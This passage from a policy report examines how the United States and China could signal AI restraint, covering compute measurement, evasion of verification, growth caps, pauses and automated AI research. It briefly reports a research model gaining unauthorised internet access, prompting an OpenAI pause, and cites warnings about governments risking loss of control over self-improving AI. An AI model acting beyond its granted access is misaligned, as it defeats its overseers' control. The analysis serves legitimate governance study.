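- limit automated AI research
- put frontier AI under civilian control
- relax its export controls
- release its best model with open weights

Within every group, the experimenters would also randomly vary whether foreign inspectors had confirmed the step and whether the state could reverse it in a month or only in three years. Each step would need several wordings, because wording seems to have changed Quek's scores so much.

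Respondents would then estimate separately how likely the state was to be seeking a DSA and how likely it was to use one against their country. A compute cap might lower only the first estimate, and civilian control might lower only the second. Respondents would also say whether they supported sabotaging the state's AI projects, because a signal that improves the state's image without reducing support for sabotage achieves little.

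The experiment would need about 390 people in each group, or a little over 3,100 in each country, to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect (a fifth of a standard deviation). That is enough to compare each step with the speech alone. Comparing all seven steps with one another takes 21 tests, and about one of them would look significant by chance even if the steps all worked equally well. Correcting for this with a stricter standard would require roughly 750 people per group, or 6,000 per country, a large sample but a feasible one for an online survey.

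A survey can show which signals people believe, but not whether those signals are reliable evidence of restraint. To test reliability, the experimenters could add a game like Yoder and Haynes's, in which some players earn extra money by dominating their partner. All players would choose from the same menu of signals, with payoffs that imitate what a state would give up under each restraint. If the players rewarded for dominating chose a signal as often as the others did, it would be poor evidence of restraint, however many survey respondents believed it. The experimenters could then ask retired officials from both countries to judge the most promising signals, first alone and then in groups, to see whether discussion makes the officials harder to convince.

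## Measuring compute: what outsiders can see and what disclosure adds

Publishing figures on compute would be the easiest of those seven steps for a government to take. Rivals could also start checking the figures at once, because they can already see much of the hardware. A few hundred thousand AI chips need enormous buildings, as much electricity as a city and machinery to carry away the heat, so they are much harder to hide than a new algorithm, which fits on a memory stick. The chips also come from few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that three companies make the fast memory the chips depend on, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors.

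Chips vary in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would have the same peak performance.

### Who has the compute

Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November. The site's computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee came next with 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

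New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2, but Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity because it gets more computing out of each watt. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from Epoch AI's figure of roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total computing capacity grew by a similar amount, 2.6-fold in a year. The largest computing capacity at any single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

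Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world.

### How outsiders measure it

An analyst can estimate how many chips a data centre holds from a satellite image, mostly by counting the fans on its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation. The analyst estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, size and number of fans, multiplies by the number of units, and subtracts an allowance for heat from other equipment. Dividing the remaining power by what each chip needs, including its share of the server and network,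 gives the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

About 80 percent of Epoch's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. If Epoch puts a site at 100 megawatts, the real figure is probably between 71 and 140. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch once mistook the condensers at Fairwater for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

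Small sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but none of the smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

The method also works in China, but it requires more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents at the site. Analysts took the coloured blur of moving fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside as signs that buildings were running. They used a local government notice to estimate when the next building would open, and they had to infer which Huawei chips the site used.

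Permits show what a company plans to build. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and these often list the number of generators and the power of each. At many sites the generators could power the whole site at full load, though this is less common at the largest sites. Plans also change, and some local governments don't put permits online. Epoch compared six estimates for Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

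Electricity records show how much power a site actually uses. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But a rival would need the utility's cooperation to see the records, and some other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

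Sales figures cover the whole stock of chips, including those in buildings nobody has found. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales by taking reported revenue, estimating how much came from each chip and dividing by that chip's likely price. The AMD estimates are uncertain because the company does not report its AI chip sales separately. Figures for Huawei are even less certain. Estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, according to SemiAnalysis, though the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Analysts can also compare sales estimates with the supply of memory and other components.

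Outsiders can know that a company sold a chip without knowing who has it. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Customs records help analysts estimate each country's share of the stock, but they can be badly wrong. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that recorded imports and domestic production account for only half of American consumption of all types of chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

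Company filings help to show who uses a data centre, which satellites cannot do. Epoch's sources for Colossus 2, for example, include SpaceX's stock-market filing. But contracts between AI companies and the firms that rent computers to them are often secret.

Intelligence agencies can also draw on intercepted orders and human sources, but they do not publish their error rates. Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much investigators in general might miss. Court cases and press reports describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes that such investigations detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, but allows for 10 to 80 percent. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

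Public knowledge of AI compute has improved quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its list covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch's current database of data centres covers about 46 percent of AI compute, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are American, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the figures for China as lower bounds.

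### What a state could declare

A government could fill many of these gaps itself.

| Declaration | What outsiders know without it | How they could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Many of the large ones, few of the small | Satellite images, electricity records, visits |
| Number of chips | Estimates from sales and cooling | Makers' sales records, spot counts |
| Power draw | Capacity, but seldom actual use | Utility bills, independent meters |
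| Largest training runs | Mostly what companies announce | Monitoring devices that still need research |
| Capacity reserved for the government | Very little | Contracts, budgets, interviews with staff |

Some of this reporting already happens. American companies give local authorities a good deal of information when they apply for permits. OpenAI has gone further than any other frontier laboratory by voluntarily disclosing its computing capacity, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Outsiders still have to estimate how many chips that capacity powers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 capacity at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. A chip count from OpenAI would remove most of that uncertainty.

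Inspectors could check a national chip count by picking serial numbers at random from the makers' sales records and asking to see those chips. If a tenth of the chips were missing from the declared sites, a sample of 30 would include at least one missing chip 96 percent of the time. If only one chip in a hundred were missing, a sample of 300 would include one about as often. Inspectors would have to allow for chips that had broken or moved, but they could make far fewer visits than a full count would take. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also proposes spot checks of sales data. It argues that even a secret government programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

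Because the sample relies on sales records, it would miss smuggled chips, and a government could press its own chipmakers to leave some sales out. A registry that tracked every chip from factory to destruction would be harder to falsify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares such a registry to the accounting of nuclear material and describes it as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023.

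Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that the authorities would notice if many chips stopped answering at once. A cheating state could still combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones in a single training run.

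A data centre's electricity use is better evidence of its AI work if it runs nothing else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends separating AI chips from other computers. It also recommends keeping the chips off military bases, where inspectors might see other secrets. By its estimate, governments could do both within one or two years.

Declarations would have to be frequent. If a country's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, it would grow by about 27 percent in three months, so even an accurate annual figure would soon be badly out of date.

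### Could a state hide half a million chips?

Suppose a state declares five million H100-equivalents, and its rivals can estimate the total only to within 10 percent. The true total could be 5.5 million, so they have to allow for the equivalent of 500,000 hidden H100s.

That would be enough for a frontier training run. The largest run known to Epoch AI produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. An H100 can perform almost 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple calculations a second. If 500,000 of them worked at 30 percent of that speed, together they would perform about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> a second. They could repeat the Grok 4 run in

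(5 × 10<sup>26</sup>) / (3 × 10<sup>20</sup>) ≈ 1.7 million seconds

or just under three weeks. For a run twice as large, Epoch's Josh You estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a company would need at least 200,000 chips. The hidden stock would lose value as the frontier moved on, however. In late 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later might use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, five times as many as the state has hidden.

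An error of 10 percent may be realistic for a set of known sites. If Epoch's errors at different sites were independent, overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel, and its total for 25 sites of equal size would be within about 9 percent of the truth nine times out of ten. But Epoch applies the same cooling model at many sites, so a flaw in the model could make all the estimates too high or all too low. National totals are less certain. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and estimates of smuggled chips alone span a range of 1.3 million.

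Even if chips are missing from the count, the state would still need somewhere to put them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts, including servers and networking. At that rate, 500,000 would need about 750 megawatts, nearly as much as Abilene, and satellites would have a good chance of finding a site that size. The state could split the chips among fifty sites, each near the limit of detection, but it would then have to keep fifty workforces quiet, and training across distant sites is less efficient.

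Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide a large cluster on the seabed. The state could manage power and cooling, but repairs would be impractical. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, interruptions occurred about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour, with nobody on site to make repairs. Rivals could also track the world's sixty or so cable-laying ships. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely hiding places.

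Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Under the same assumptions as before, a site with 100,000 would need a little over three months to repeat the Grok 4 run. Satellites and sales figures together therefore leave much less room for cheating than sales figures alone, but they still leave some.

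### What a chip count leaves out

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they were being used for. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. Such a company could roughly double its research compute without buying more chips if it was willing to cut off its customers. A government might also requisition compute from outside the leading laboratories. According to Epoch AI, the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

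The unit of measurement can also mislead. Raw computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, grew 2.6-fold in one year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Automated AI research depends on running many agents at once, so a rival worried about it would underestimate the change if it looked only at H100-equivalents.

National totals also depend on whether they include the computers a country's companies use abroad. Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, a practice American rules generally permit. Pacific Forum describes Malaysia as a centre both for smuggling and for legal Chinese investment in such data centres. A declaration that covered only computers on Chinese soil would omit these data centres. A state could instead declare the computers its companies use abroad as well as those at home, and the host countries and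 cloud providers could confirm the figures.

Accurate figures may still frighten people. In May 2025 the American intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project published a report that treated China's new data centres as part of a state campaign to dominate AI (Strider, 2025). If China's tenth of the world's compute can look like a bid for dominance, an official declaration that the United States has about seven tenths is unlikely to calm Beijing.

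An American declaration of computing capacity would tell Beijing little that was both new and alarming, because Beijing can already see the largest American sites. The useful part would be what Beijing cannot see, especially how much capacity the US government has reserved for itself. Verification that this share was small would be only mildly reassuring, because Beijing may see little difference between private American laboratories and the state, and Washington could reserve more later. If China proved that its own stock of AI chips was small, that might calm Washington, but it would also show how well American export controls were working.

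### How good a signal is disclosure?

Rivals can observe large data centres well and national compute totals fairly well, but they have a poor view of how the chips are used. Disclosure would add most to what they know about China's compute, since outsiders know least about it.

Publishing the figures does little to distinguish restrained states from aggressive ones. It is easy to do and leaves the state with all its chips, so a state seeking a DSA could publish an honest count and keep building. Spot checks would help somewhat, because a state with a secret cluster would risk exposure, while an honest one would risk only the secrets that inspectors might learn. But counting chips would not expose an aggressive state that did all its work at declared sites.

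A government can stop publishing data about its compute overnight, but rivals would still have the addresses and could keep watching the buildings, which at Horinger took about two years each to go from first shell to full operation. Their figures for the chips inside would go out of date much faster, since a stock growing 2.6-fold a year doubles in about nine months. If the state had been reporting every quarter, a missed report would warn rivals long before the stock doubled.

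## Capping compute growth and pausing development

To lower its chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a state has to accept some limit on what it builds or trains, because disclosure does not change how much compute it has.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What it restrains | What it leaves free | How fast the state could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the stock of compute | The total computing power in the country | How the state uses its chips, and better algorithms | Slowly, if it never built the data centres and power plants |
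| Cap on the growth of compute | How fast that total rises | Everything the state already has, plus the permitted growth | Slowly, and more slowly the longer the cap has lasted |
| Limit on the size of training runs | The compute that goes into any one new model | Buying chips, running existing models, training many smaller ones | Within days |
| Full pause | All training of new frontier models | Chips, staff, plans and usually the use of existing models | Within days |

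A cap on a state's stock of chips has to count their total computing power, because under a cap on the number of chips the state could still add computing power by replacing old chips with faster ones. A limit on training runs has to add up the compute of successive runs, or a developer could build a large model in several permitted steps.

A pause also becomes easier to reverse over time if the state keeps buying chips. If its compute grows 2.5-fold during a one-year pause, a training run that would have taken 100 days at the start would take 40 at the end. A growth cap becomes harder to reverse over time, because each year the state falls further behind the compute it would otherwise have had.

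### The arithmetic of a growth cap

Take a state whose compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, and suppose it agrees to grow only 1.5-fold. After three years it has about 3.4 times its starting compute instead of 15.6 times, so it has given up a factor of 4.6. If it then drops the cap and returns to 2.5-fold growth, it needs

log 4.6 / log 2.5 ≈ 1.7 years

to reach the level it would have had on the day the cap ended. Each year under the cap adds nearly seven months to this figure. But a rival that never accepted a cap would have kept growing in the meantime, and the state would catch up with that rival only by growing faster than it did. An honest government therefore takes a real risk if it caps its compute alone.

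The growth factor of 2.5 comes from Epoch AI's estimate of how fast worldwide sales of AI computing power are growing, but a single state's computing power could grow faster or slower. A state that broke its cap might grow faster by outbidding other buyers, or slower if they had already reserved the factories' output. It would need 1.1 years to recover with fourfold growth and 2.2 years with twofold growth.

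Better algorithms weaken the cap much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continues under the cap, after three years developers could reach that level with one twenty-seventh of the calculations, so each chip would do the work of 27.

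| After three years | Compute alone | Compute and algorithms together |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without the cap | 15.6-fold | 422-fold |
| Growth with the cap | 3.4-fold | 91-fold |
| Extra time to reach the uncapped level if the cap stays | 3.8 years | 1 year |
| Time to reach it if the state drops the cap | 1.7 years | 9 months |

A cap that seems to hold a state back by almost four years may hold it back by only one. A single discovery could weaken the cap even more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is more than the state gave up in three years.

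Progress may also have sped up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the cap would delay the state by only about seven months. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap might also slow algorithmic progress, which would restrain the state more than the table suggests.

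Rivals would need some time to notice a breach. A state that secretly returned to 2.5-fold growth would exceed its limit by 29 percent after six months and 67 percent after a year. If its rivals' estimates could be wrong by 40 percent, the excess would take about eight months to grow larger than that error. That is uncomfortably close to the nine months in the table, although new construction might reveal the breach sooner.

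How long a state needs to recover also depends on what it has left unbuilt. Idle chips can restart in days, while a new power plant or chip factory takes years. A state could stay within its cap and still finish the buildings and power supply for far more chips than the cap allows, leaving only the chips to be delivered. A rival should therefore look at power plants and empty data centers as well as chips, and a state that wants to be believed should delay building whatever takes longest.

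### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter regime. They drafted it because they think that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. Reassurance between states is a side benefit, but potentially a large one, since no member would be developing the kind of AI that rivals expect to produce a DSA.

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its executive council. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times that many calculations, and Grok 4 about 500 times. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving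 cars.

Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 30 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 12 days to reach the lower threshold and more than three years to reach the upper one. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether chips were running old models or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices in the chips might later replace many inspections.

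Limits on training runs would become less effective over time without limits on research. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, a run of 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> calculations could in five years produce what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today, and it would not need approval. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, as well as research that could defeat the monitoring. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, while inspectors would check that the permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods.

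This is the weakest part of the plan, and the rest depends on it. A government would have a good chance of hiding a few hundred loyal researchers in an ordinary office building, much as the Soviet Union hid its work on biological weapons.

Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take other measures to disrupt the offender's project. The draft keeps the threat of preventive action but gives it a clearer trigger, which partly answers Mazarr's complaint that a policy of sabotage has no obvious threshold for striking.

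The draft also lets members keep their chips. Scher and colleagues admit that a country which openly broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly, but that it might need a decade or more if members had dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They accept having less time to respond to a breach so that people can keep using today's AI.

The proposed halt was meant to begin before anyone had trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research. After that point, a country with many chips could keep advancing by running many copies of the models it already had, so governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. If Amodei is right about the summer of 2026, the leading companies are close to that point or past it, and the plan may already be behind schedule.

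### Proposals to slow down, and the response

Most proposals in 2026 have asked for less than a halt. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as controlling when developers within a jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Better algorithms would not undermine such a limit, because it applies to what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. But although a rival can estimate the size of a data centre from a satellite image, it has no comparable way to judge the abilities of a model it cannot test.

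Lifland and colleagues previously published a plan that began with international coordination. They now suggest that the United States might regulate its own companies first. They argue that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the general idea the same day, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

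None of this amounts to a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The November essay proposes American legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing.

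These proposals are, by design, weak reassurance for China. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. Berkowitz reported that on the day the essay came out, Anthropic's head of public policy also called on the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. An official in Beijing who read both statements could reasonably conclude that the company wanted everyone to slow down while China stayed behind.

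Neither government welcomed the idea. On 14 September, ten days before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering" (Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). According to Forlini, people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead.

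At the end of September the White House and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These measures concern how carefully a company works, so a company could satisfy all of them while doubling its compute every few months. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

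### What outsiders could confirm about OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused some of its work, which makes it a useful test of what a rival could verify. In August 2026 it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

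Outsiders had few ways to check the announcements. The cooling fans at OpenAI's data centres would have kept running because the company was still serving customers. It could also have moved the idle chips to other research, so even the electricity use might not have changed. Outsiders also could not tell which models counted as the most capable, or whether staff used the time to prepare the next training run.

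Evaluators with the access that Amodei proposes could have answered most of these questions by looking at the schedule of jobs on the company's computers and talking to the engineers. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But a foreign government would still have to decide whether to trust them, particularly if all of them were American.

Even a perfectly verified pause of this kind would reveal little about American aims, since OpenAI was responding to a problem with its own models. The September pause also lasted only eleven days, whereas Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up during a US-only pause. An aggressive government would have strong reason to avoid a pause that long, because it would lose most of its lead.

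### Chips in a country that could seize them

A government could make its restraint more credible by placing some of its compute under another country's physical control. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. American companies would keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. Unlike an ordinary deposit, the chips could stay abroad indefinitely because their owners could still use them.

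One problem with the arrangement is that an aggressive state might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the aggressor would have to strike both countries at once.

The deposit would also have to keep growing. If a state put a third of its compute abroad and then added chips only at home, with its total compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the share abroad would fall to about 2 percent after three years. The penalty is also smaller than it looks, because at that growth rate, losing half its compute would set the state back by only about nine months. Seizing the chips would not deprive the state of its trained models, since it could keep copies at home.

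Patell and Guest intend the deposit to guarantee a promise not to exploit a DSA, but it would probably work better as a guarantee of a compute cap. A state would exceed the cap before it had a DSA, when the host could still seize the chips and losing them would still hurt the state. The hard part would be finding a host that both sides trusted and that could protect the chips from thieves and spies, including the host's own.

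### Would a slower race be more dangerous?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed or what they intend. Kreps compares this period to 1945–1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. On this view, slowing the race would prolong the ambiguity. Once AGI arrives, it might also help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

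In another chapter, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger. Companies in a hurry take less care, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers once had months with some new models, but by 2025 they typically had days or weeks. Brundage also fears that governments would have too little time to think. They took many years to work out stable deterrence during the Cold War, but AI could change the strategic situation in weeks. A government that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might attack first.

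The two disagree partly because they had different forecasts. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so the period of ambiguity would be very long. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, AI would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. If the ambiguous period will be short anyway, a cap that adds a year to it does less harm than Kreps's argument implies, and governments that have hardly begun to prepare need the extra year more.

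Kreps also assumes that rivals can observe one another's progress reasonably well, and recommends tracking compute and energy use so that states can signal restraint. A monitored cap would require the same tracking and make it more useful, because figures would go out of date more slowly. If a state's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a rival relying on a year-old figure will underestimate it by 60 percent. At 1.5-fold growth, the rival will underestimate it by a third.

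Kreps's warning applies much more strongly to a pause that nobody can verify. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and would have fewer product releases and published results to judge by. The collection's editors think the dispute depends partly on whether competitive pressure makes governments and companies less open. It probably does, and if so, a faster race is unlikely to be the transparent one Kreps has in mind.

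### Does counting suit a general-purpose technology?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. Like Vaynman and Volpe, they stress that the same model can do harmless and hostile work without any change an inspector could see. (Dodge and Hochberg note that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article.) They conclude that compute, trained models and engineering talent cannot be subject to inspections or ceilings.

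This is a good argument against rules on what states may do with AI, but it is less persuasive against a cap on compute, which applies whatever the chips are doing and is therefore expensive but possible. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict controls on chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing, to keep all three from China. Those controls would also require governments to know where the chips are and who is using them.

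Their point about cheating is stronger. They expect courts to make American companies obey a treaty, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure its own side breaks it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They also describe evasion of the current controls, such as misstating where servers were going, and report that at least eleven Chinese organisations have sought restricted American chips through cloud services. A national cap that ignored computers rented abroad could be evaded in the same way. This evidence is a reason to distrust an unmonitored cap and to expect that monitoring would have to be intrusive. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that such intrusiveness could be enough to prevent a deal.

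### Would a cap freeze the leader's advantage?

The Chinese suspicion that a slowdown would preserve the American lead has a counterpart within the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive called for a slower one. Dodge and Hochberg fear instead that a slowdown would erode the American lead. They think China wants arms control because it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up.

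China may fear that a limit would lock in the American lead in AI, and the United States may fear that it would end that lead. Either could be right, depending on the kind of limit and how well it is enforced. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If a cap held both countries' compute growth to 1.5-fold a year, the ratio would stay at about seven to one for as long as the cap lasted, much as the naval treaty of 1922 fixed Japan's inferiority in battleships. If China cheated, it would catch up. A limit on the size of training runs would instead set the same ceiling for both countries, so a seven-fold advantage in chips would no longer allow a larger run. Scher and colleagues accordingly list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

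As Yoder's account of arms control implies, an American cap would reassure Beijing most if it let China gain ground. If American compute grew 1.5-fold a year and China's grew 2.5-fold, the American lead would fall from about seven to one to about 1.6 to one in three years, and the two countries would be level in just under four. Washington would probably reject this, for the reasons Dodge and Hochberg give. A milder version could let China's compute grow faster only until it reached half the American total, which would take about two and a half years. In either case, China would have to obtain the chips, and American export controls currently limit which ones it can buy.

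## Limits on automating AI research

Rivals have particular reason to fear automated AI research because it could turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose one country is six months ahead, and AI then doubles the pace of its research while its rival's pace stays the same. A year later, it leads by 18 months of progress at the old pace. If AI instead makes its research ten times faster, the lead grows to nine and a half years. The rival could avoid this by automating its own research or stealing the leader's results, but a worried government would not want to count on either.

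Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for research that AI systems carry out entirely on their own, rather than assisting people as they do today. They argue that the prospect of dominance might tempt governments to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of their AI. A state that chose not to automate its AI research would be giving up what may be the most plausible route to a decisive strategic advantage.

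### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) give detailed figures on how the companies' staff use AI. The table also includes another Anthropic figure, which Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

| Measure | Figure | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
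| Share of Anthropic's new code written by its model Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Some code matters far more than the rest |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, spring 2026 against 2024 | 8 times as much | AI may write longer or worse code |
| Anthropic researchers' own estimate of their output with AI, March 2026 | 4 times as much (median) | People tend to overestimate the benefit |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | People still supervise and approve the work |
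| Time AI agents work for each human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, August 2026 | 3.1 workdays | Long hours may produce little |

AI is much better at carrying out research than at choosing it. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. At OpenAI, high-level planning accounts for very little of what agents write. People there also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

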